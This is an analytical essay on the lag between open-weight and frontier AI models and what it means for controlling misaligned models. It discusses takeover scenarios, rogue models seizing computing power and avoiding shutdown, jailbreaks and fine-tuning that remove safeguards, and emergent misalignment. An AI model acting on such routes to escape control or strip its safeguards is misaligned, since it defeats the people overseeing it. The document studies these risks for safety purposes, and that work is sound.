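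Suppose the frontier improves by g points a year on some scale of capability, and open models trail it by L years. Open models are then always g × L points behind. If danger depends on absolute capability, open models become dangerous L years after the frontier does, so the lead delays the danger by L years. If danger depends on relative capability, and defenders are safe as long as they are at least m points ahead, then open models remain contained for as long as g × L is at least m, which could be indefinitely.

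If the frontier improves by 10 points a year and open models lag by six months, they are 5 points behind, and a defence that needs a 4-point advantage holds. If progress slows to 6 points a year and the lag stays the same, the advantage falls to 3 points and the defence fails. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar danger when leaders approach a performance ceiling, where further improvement is impossible or no longer useful, and others catch up. A lag in months can therefore be misleading unless we also know roughly how much better the leading models are at the tasks that matter for defence. The gap also differs between tasks. In British government tests reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, open models trailed further on long hacking operations than on narrow cyber tasks.

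In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky treats danger as a matter of a system's absolute capability. He assumes that a sufficiently capable misaligned system would kill everyone, and that chips and knowledge of AI methods will keep spreading. He writes that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, an agreement among all the powerful developers to hold back would only delay this, because weaker developers would eventually reach the same capability. Preventing it would require halting both hardware and software progress everywhere.

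On this view, a lab can't make the world safe by building a weak system and controlling it, because somebody else will build a stronger one. The lab would need what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a use of AI drastic enough to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. His example is destroying all the world's specialised chips, which he offers to show how much power is required, not as a proposal. He argues that no system that is safe because it is weak could carry out such an act. This is a problem for control, since a model capable of a pivotal act would also be the hardest kind to contain.

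Even successful alignment may not remove the time limit. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd supposes that people have learned to build general AI systems that do what their owners intend. If nobody then carries out a pivotal act, he expects more and more people to have systems that can improve themselves. He sees the number of owners as the problem, and better safety work at the first lab does not reduce that number.

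Alexander mostly treats danger as relative. He puts the lead of closed models over open ones at about six months and expects it to last. If the closed models are aligned and the open ones are dangerous, he argues, the closed ones will have six months to warn people and help them prepare. He thinks defenders will have the advantage over attackers even after that, so the threat of a takeover from open weights is limited. But he also says that nobody knows how to align AI yet, and that alignment research might take years. His conclusion therefore assumes that the labs will have solved misalignment, which is the problem control is meant to manage.

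Daniel Kokotajlo makes a bolder version of the argument. Dickson had complained, in his second post on open models, that Kokotajlo and his co-authors left such models out of their scenario. A comment in the later discussion points to an apparent inconsistency. The scenario presents the best models of early 2028 as terrifying. With a one-year lag, the public would have equally capable models by early 2029, yet nothing in the story happens as a result.

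In a reply quoted in Dickson's *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), Kokotajlo says the world would have changed too much by then for it to matter. He imagines a minor lab publishing the equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, when an "army of superintelligences" would be working for governments and companies. They would probably find any terrorist group that used the model to build a biological weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if they didn't. He said he wasn't confident of this.

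Dickson replies that such a defence amounts to worldwide surveillance of anyone who uses open models, backed by military force. He argues that no country could impose this alone, even if its AI systems made it technically possible. He also points out that in February 2026 leading models could already help with some of the work of making a biological weapon, while the army of superintelligences didn't exist. So a capability can become dangerous before any model is strong enough to defend against it, and the relative view holds only if the defence comes first.

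In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario lets the leading AI gain enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. If defences improve across society, a model has to be much more capable to do the same damage, whether it comes from a leading lab or from a download. Some of that improvement could come from open models.

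### What controlled models could do for the defence

The most direct defence of control appeared in the comments under Dickson's 2025 post. A commenter who researches techniques for reducing the risk from misaligned models accepted that some developers would take no precautions, but argued that the world would still be better off if other developers, preferably the more powerful ones, had controlled or aligned their models. Those models could defend against attacks from uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in AI research.

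This goes further than hoping that careful developers win the market, because the controlled models would also help defend against the others. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that they could find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A developer might do this even with a model it suspects is misaligned, since other people can check a patch before installing it. Pilz and colleagues also warn that a model that is hard to control could be hard to use for defence. If danger is relative, control therefore still matters after comparable weights spread, because it lets the leading developer make use of its lead.

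Good defence can require the freedoms that control takes away. According to Pilz and colleagues, a cybersecurity system might need access to sensitive networks and permission to make decisions in real time without human approval. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might require reading their private messages. A lab that confines its model to an isolated environment can use it to write patches, but not to fight off an attack in progress on a hospital's computers. The lab may have to choose between making its model safer and making it more useful for defence.

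Some attacks may also be much easier to carry out than to defend against. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with one model, for which even a somewhat better model might not find a cure. In such areas, the danger depends little on how good the defender's model is. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), Otto and SammyDMartin propose defences for computer systems, biology and physical infrastructure, and against two kinds of takeover: a sudden attack before anyone has deployed the AI widely, and a coordinated strike by systems that people have gradually come to rely on. They point out that the defending AI has to obey the law while the attacking one doesn't, and that an attacker who wins decisively in one area can break the defence in all the others. They conclude that the balance between offence and defence is uncertain even if alignment is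 solved.

Danger is therefore unlikely to be all absolute or all relative. The danger from software flaws looks fairly relative, because a defender with a better model can find and fix them first, provided that people install the fixes. The danger from biological weapons looks much closer to absolute. Loss of control could involve either kind, depending on what a rogue model did, so a single verdict on the value of a lead is hard to defend.

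*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that most rogue models wouldn't do very much. It argues that misaligned open models might spread across the internet but would gain little power that way, and that AI systems inside influential institutions are a greater worry. This supports a focus on labs even if open models are not harmless. The thread suggests that open models should ideally lag the frontier by a year or two. If they looked likely to catch up, it proposes that developers give defenders access to a new model for a period before publishing the weights, much as researchers who find a software flaw give the maker time to fix it.

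### Abilities that surface after release

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that a published model's level of capability is fixed. A commenter on Dickson's post relied on this assumption in proposing that developers stop publishing weights before models can do AI research on their own, or copy themselves and adapt to new surroundings without human help. Another commenter replied that this limit would be insufficient, because people can later draw abilities out of a model that nobody could get from it at release.

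One example is Llama-3-405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Nobody could then cheaply turn it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of steps before answering. By February 2025, a public dataset of only 1,000 worked examples was enough to do so at very low cost. People who had already downloaded the weights could now give the model a capability that Meta had not been able to test for. In this case it made little practical difference, because DeepSeek had already published R1, a reasoning model that was much cheaper to run.

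In September 2024, two days after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, Vladimir Nesov wrote in *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* (2024) that open models at the level of GPT-4 didn't seem capable of dangerous thinking. But OpenAI had shown that further training could make a model of that level produce useful long chains of reasoning, so the open models' apparent lack of dangerous capability might be misleading.

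This weakens the "mainly a labs problem" view, and better disclosure wouldn't change that. Suppose a lab found a dangerous ability in its newest model and reported it at once, and every developer stopped publishing weights that day. People would still have the models they had already downloaded. If the ability came mainly from a new training technique and not from a much larger model, anyone who learned the technique might be able to give an old model the same ability.

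The commenter concluded that people should judge how far AI has spread by how much computing power went into training the published models and how well those models predict text, rather than by what they can currently do. Someone else objected that this came too late for models such as Llama 3. Both were right. These measures are a better guide to what a model might become, but they offer no way to withdraw a model that has already been published. They also can't be used to predict which abilities will emerge or when.

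Latent abilities are less of a problem for a defence that relies on relative capability. A technique that improves an old open model will often improve the leader's newer one too, so the gap between them may survive. But if danger depends on reaching a fixed level of capability, keeping that gap does not help, and every sufficiently large open release adds to the stock of models that could later reach that level.

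### Computing power as a remaining limit

Someone who has downloaded a model still needs chips to run it. One commenter under Dickson's post thought this limit was central to the superintelligence strategy that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had recently proposed. On the commenter's reading, the three assume that nobody can stop major states from building or stealing frontier models, so the only barrier left is the computing power to run them. Open weights make it trivial for weaker groups to obtain a model, but don't supply the computing power to run it on a large scale. Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, makes a related complaint in *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*. He thinks critics wrongly assume that anyone who downloads a model can reproduce what it does for its developer, even without the developer's chips and software.

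Alexander sees the same limit on improving a model. In 2016 he opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone with a copy be their own frontier lab. Instead, he writes, people who hold the weights can use a model but not improve on it. That is too strong, since the Llama example shows that cheap further training can add important abilities. But building the next generation of models still takes a great many chips, which keeps most holders of weights from overtaking the labs.

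How much protection this gives depends on how an AI system would take control. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AI systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and have more resources, and could take control if they worked together. A takeover of that kind needs a vast number of copies. If eight chips can run one copy, a group with 80 chips has ten AI workers, while a lab with 80,000 chips has 10,000. A gap of that size supports Greenblatt's argument that the lab still has to guard its own copy.

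The group could rent more chips, but most of the world's AI computing power probably belongs to a small number of cloud companies. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these companies could check their customers' identities, monitor for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. This wouldn't stop a state with its own data centres. A rogue model might also take other people's computing power. In a test by Air and colleagues, open-weight models did this on poorly defended machines when instructed to.

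Other tasks need almost no computing power. A single copy of a capable model can give someone clear instructions for making a weapon and help when an experiment fails, so limits on chips do little against this sort of misuse. Loss of control might not need many copies either, if the model were intelligent enough. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a system with internet access orders custom-made proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them, producing a weapon that kills everyone. This takes very little hardware but far more ability than any human scientist has. Limits on computing power are thus most useful against models of about human ability and less useful against more capable ones.

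Someone will probably attempt whatever harm the available models make possible. In April 2023 an anonymous developer set up ChaosGPT, a program built on a primitive AI agent, and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage. Dickson takes the episode as a sign that people will eventually give such goals to far more capable models.

The limit may also loosen with time, because better chips and methods make models cheaper to run as well as to train. If running costs fell fourfold a year, like the training costs in the table, the group that can afford ten copies today could afford about 10,000 in five years. On the same budget, the lab could go from 10,000 copies to about 10 million. Whether the group would then be more dangerous would depend on whether 10,000 copies could do irreparable harm when the defenders have 10 million.

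## How far open-weight models trail the leading ones

In most estimates since late 2025, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by two to ten months. The range is wide because researchers use different tests and count from different dates. A lab guarding a suspect model can plan far more safety work if it expects to have a capability to itself for ten months rather than two.

Researchers measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first reached that score. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, which put it 130 days, or 4.3 months, behind.

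This method gives the age of the closed models that open ones now match. A lab with a new model would rather know how long open models will take to match it, which nobody can measure until it happens. The two figures are equal if everyone keeps improving at the same steady pace, but they can differ a lot if the pace changes.

### Estimates of general capability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that open models had trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Its 2024 estimate of about a year is outdated. Much of the difference from that estimate must come from the change of method rather than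 from improvement in open models, since the three-month average also covers 2023 and 2024.

Epoch uses a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Those scores put it at least five months behind on the day it came out. But each score could be off by several points, so Kimi K2.6 can count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or a newer model under Epoch's rule.

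If Epoch required the open model's score to be higher outright, its estimate of the average lag for 2026 would be six months instead of four. Six months seems to fit the eight-point gap better, because eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The most recent general estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is shorter. It uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight releases trailed by between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024) and 130 days (R1).

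It is also possible to compare models by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. The length for closed models was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag was

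5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

In the same data, the length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends held, open models would catch up within a year. But Epoch's averages rose slightly between 2025 and 2026, so they don't show open models catching up.

### Estimates of hacking ability

Among dangerous abilities, researchers have measured the lag most closely for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the fullest comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and concluded that they performed like frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. In similar tests of open models from January to September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

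The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding flaws in software, taking programs apart to see how they work, or breaking codes. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran a larger set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model matched the same closed models.

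The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's main test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled.

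V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, so the upper end of AISI's range applies only to GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's testing body, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but that it lagged the US frontier.

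The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Someone could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help with tasks that the model can do occasionally, but not if it always stalls at the same step. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro 28 cents.

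AISI gives several reasons for caution. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good score doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI used fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so the seven-month figure is weaker evidence than the four-month one. It also did little to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The results cover only hacking, and AISI warns that they can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

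In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Raschka puts 95 days behind on general capability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking. The estimate and the test result could both be right, because a model three months behind would fall well short of the newest models if those had just made a large jump.

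By September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that the model could build complete, working attacks on software flaws without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model it knew to have this ability, five months earlier. That gap is based on the two models having the same kind of ability, which is a looser standard than matching scores, and Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Epoch's estimate is slightly longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

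In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held" while open models had become more capable. On release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind at hacking and, by Raschka's count, two months behind in general.

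### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January to May | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
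| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | New simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of test. Open models seem to be further behind on long or unusual work than on the questions and coding problems that make up most benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate that they were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks, which put open models about 5.7 months behind. The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can also change the result. In the Lyptus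 study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. A comparison that gives every model a small token budget may therefore miss a difference that appears only when models work for longer.

Developers can also train towards a benchmark, either on purpose or because its questions have leaked into their training data. This is much easier with public benchmarks than with private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The analysts set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. This gave about 110 measurements.

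The difference suggests that public benchmarks overstate open models' abilities, but some of it may have other causes. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have inflated closed models' scores. Some important models had not been tested on every benchmark, so the analysts had to judge which comparisons were fair. They speculate that the lag is even longer on real work, because the large closed labs have more business customers and more varied data.

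The same analysis found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had been growing since. AISI's figures for the lag in hacking fell over roughly the same period, so it is hard to say whether open models in general are catching up.

The estimated lag also depends on which dates are used. An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind to 93 in less than a month. Suppose a new open model comes out every 90 days and is always 64 days behind at release. The lag then climbs to 154 days before each new release and averages 109 days, or about three and a half months. So an estimate for release day will be shorter than an average like Epoch's, even when both describe the same facts. Some developers also offer a model as a paid service before they publish its weights, as Moonshot did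 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. For the spread of uncontrolled copies, the relevant date is when the weights are published.

All these estimates leave out unreleased models, so they tend to understate how long a lab has had a capability to itself. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch warns that leading labs sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a lab runs a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models match it five months after that, the lab has to control the model for eight months before anyone can download an equally capable one.

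### The lag that matters for loss of control

None of these studies measures how far open models trail in the abilities that would let a model escape human control. Such a study would have to compare how well open and closed models can work towards a goal for days without help, acquire computing power and avoid shutdown. It would still not measure the models' aims.

The closest substitutes for a direct test of loss-of-control abilities are tests of long, independent work. On AISI's simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leading models by about five months and GLM-5.2 by almost seven. Mozilla's analysis of task length found a lag of 4.4 months. For loss of control, roughly four to seven months from public release, plus the time the lab had the model before that, is therefore a better guess than Raschka's two or three months on a general index. It is still a guess, because a rogue model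 would also need abilities that none of these tests cover.

AISI couldn't tell why models stalled on the simulated network. The models may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain a long plan. If planning was the problem, people might be able to shrink the lag by further training copies they had already downloaded, without any new release.

Hardware adds a delay for people without access to a data centre. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year. That figure is more relevant to hobbyists than to companies or states, which can run the largest open models as soon as they are released.

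### Months behind and points behind

A change in the pace of progress affects the lag in months and the gap in capability differently. Take a gap of 8 points, with both groups improving by 2 points a month. The leaders passed the open models' present level four months ago, so the lag is four months. (These are round numbers for illustration, although the 8 points and four months match Epoch's averages.)

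Now suppose the leading labs double their speed to 4 points a month and open models continue at 2. After six months, the leaders have gained 24 points and the open models 12, so the gap has grown from 8 points to 20. But the leaders passed the open models' new level one month after speeding up, which was five months ago, so the lag has grown only from four months to five.

If open models also start improving twice as fast, the gap stays at 8 points, but the lag falls from four months to two because the leading models gain 8 points in half the time.

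| Months since the change | Only leaders speed up: gap | Only leaders speed up: lag | Only leaders speed up: wait for open models to match today's leader | Both speed up: gap | Both speed up: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 points | 4 months | 4 months | 8 points | 4 months |
| 4 | 16 points | 4 months | 8 months | 8 points | 2 months |
| 6 | 20 points | 5 months | 10 months | 8 points | 2 months |
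| 12 | 32 points | 8 months | 16 months | 8 points | 2 months |

If only the leaders speed up, the lag stays the same for the first four months, even though the capability gap doubles, because open models are still reaching levels that the leaders reached at the old speed. The wait for open models to match the newest closed model starts growing immediately, and after six months it is twice the measured lag.

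If only the leading labs speed up, a lab with a misaligned model will have each new model to itself for longer, and defenders with access to it will have a growing advantage over anyone using an open-weight model. Control then matters more, because for most of a year nothing outside the leading labs would be as dangerous as the model inside. If everyone speeds up, the lab has half as long to learn from its model before an equal one is available to download, so its safety research would have to go twice as fast to get the same amount done.

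Evidence suggests that at least one leader has sped up by about this much. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. The estimate covers one company and one kind of task, and outsiders can't check it fully because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

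It is less clear whether open-weight developers will speed up as well. Anthropic said it withheld the evidence because publishing it could help other developers go faster, which suggests the company thinks its rivals haven't yet found all the same methods. Those rivals also have weaker models to help with their research, and many have fewer chips. But they can use open models that are only months behind and learn from the leaders' outputs through distillation. AISI found in December that the lag in hacking had broadly held. That doesn't settle the question, because in the example, the lag also stays steady for the first four months after the leaders alone speed up.

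## What tests of open-weight models show about safeguards and misalignment

Someone who runs a downloaded model starts with only the safeguards its developer built into the weights. Most tests of those safeguards concern misuse. Researchers ask an open-weight model for harmful help and count its refusals, or retrain it and see how long the refusals last. Other experiments look for harmful behavior that nobody requested, which is closer to loss of control.

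### Refusals in two Chinese models

In 2026 the safety non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of hacking tasks and a set of biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

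The US government's testers got a more mixed result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round refusals). But it never refused in ten longer tasks, which gave it up to 300 turns to build a working attack on a known software flaw. The model seems to react more to a stated malicious purpose than to the work itself, which would explain why SaferAI saw no refusals. Such a safeguard would do little against misalignment, because a model pursuing its own aims has no user stating a malicious purpose.

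These comparisons also make closed models look safer than their weights alone would be. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, but it tested the closed models as the public gets them, including any separate software that their developers use to screen for dangerous subjects. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run the model without that software. CAISI describes its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts and did not modify the weights.

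Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request, for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those companies can at least patch their services when they learn of a jailbreak.

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases like this, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses before they lose control of the weights. Two weeks evidently wasn't enough, because Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between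 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

### How long trained-in safeguards last

A person with the weights can also retrain the model by fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights slightly at each step to fit a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that even the best methods for training safeguards into a finished model have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of fine-tuning meant to undo them. Researchers often report that their new defences withstand thousands of examples, but the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

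Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps of this kind of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis, reports a higher cost of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3. A criminal group could afford either, as could many hobbyists.

In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted some 7,000 publicly available models that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. Removing safeguards is therefore not rare, though the count doesn't show how many people use these models or what for.

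Few developers test how their models respond to tampering before they release the weights. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Researchers have since begun to standardise such tests. *TamperBench* (2026) applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Governments have been slower to test open-weight models. As of August, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models' hacking abilities reportedly covered only closed models.

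Some companies sell or publish filters that people can run alongside an open model. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital or bank might well want such a filter, but someone who means harm or finds it annoying can switch it off.

In principle, a careful holder of the weights could also retrain a misaligned model to improve it, but they would first need to know that something was wrong.

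### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

It is harder to give a model knowledge it never had. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about potentially dangerous biology from their models' training data. The models knew little about the subject but did as well as models trained on unfiltered data at other tasks. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text. Casper, who worked on the study, said in his talk that this was about ten times better than earlier defences added after training.

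The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. The researchers tested the models' knowledge with about 1,200 multiple-choice questions. These cover knowledge that isn't dangerous in itself but that someone would need before working on a biological weapon, according to EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the study. The study therefore shows a lasting ignorance of the subject, but not how much harder it would be to cause real harm.

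Filtering has other limits. A filtered model could still answer the questions when the researchers gave it a relevant textbook or scientific paper. Casper and colleagues add that filtering did not work well for gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about their methods for anyone to say why. It is also unclear what a developer worried about loss of control should filter out. Hacking is an obvious candidate, because a model would need it to spread to well-defended machines. But attacking software requires much of the same knowledge as writing and defending it. It is an open question whether filtering can separate the two, and a developer that sells a coding model would be reluctant to try.

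Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wants to offer advanced virology only to a vetted laboratory has to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that AE Studio developed with Anthropic. It adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology modules learn from it more often than the general weights do, and sometimes the general weights don't change at all. Most of the virology knowledge ends up in modules that the developer can later delete.

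In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting modules removed knowledge of a subject almost as effectively as never training on it, and fine-tuning the model on harmful data did not restore that knowledge. But a model that had learned everything and then undergone "unlearning" recovered nearly all its knowledge after the same fine-tuning, so the unlearning had only suppressed it.

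Modules have an advantage over filtering when developers can't label all their data. When the researchers removed the labels from half the text, modules isolated the restricted subjects better, because the virology module still tended to learn from unlabelled virology text. With four modules, a developer can also produce 16 versions of the model from one training run.

The method worked on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the largest models fell furthest behind ordinary models of the same size on the deleted subject. But larger models still knew more about that subject than smaller ones did. The largest model tested was also only about a twentieth of the size of gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products, and researchers still have to work out how to train such a model to follow instructions.

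If GRAM does scale up, a lab could use the full model internally and publish a version with the riskiest modules deleted. That would help with deliberate release, but it would help with theft only if the lab stored the modules separately and the thief failed to get them. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that a model that can learn continually might work out the missing knowledge for itself. Deleting a module also removes knowledge, while a misaligned aim could remain in the general weights.

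### Misalignment by accident

Because open models are easy to retrain, users could also make them misaligned by accident. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A company could cause this by fine-tuning an open model on flawed data for an ordinary business purpose.

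*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, was trained on risky financial advice. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions before this training, but 40.7% of its answers were misaligned afterward.

Later work suggests results like this are less common than people first thought. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 12, model size and the severity of misalignment had a correlation of 0.67, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation. A 2025 study by Dickson (not the Andrew Dickson cited above) found rates of misalignment well below 1%, though still about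 ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

One experiment can find a rate of 40% and another less than 1% because they use different models, training data and measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rates depend on a small set of test questions, which model judges the answers, and where the judge draws the line. A model that fine-tuning has made worse at its job can also look misaligned. The paper tested eight open-weight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets, tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. This matters for loss of control because a model that deceives the people running it is a bigger worry than one that gives reckless advice.

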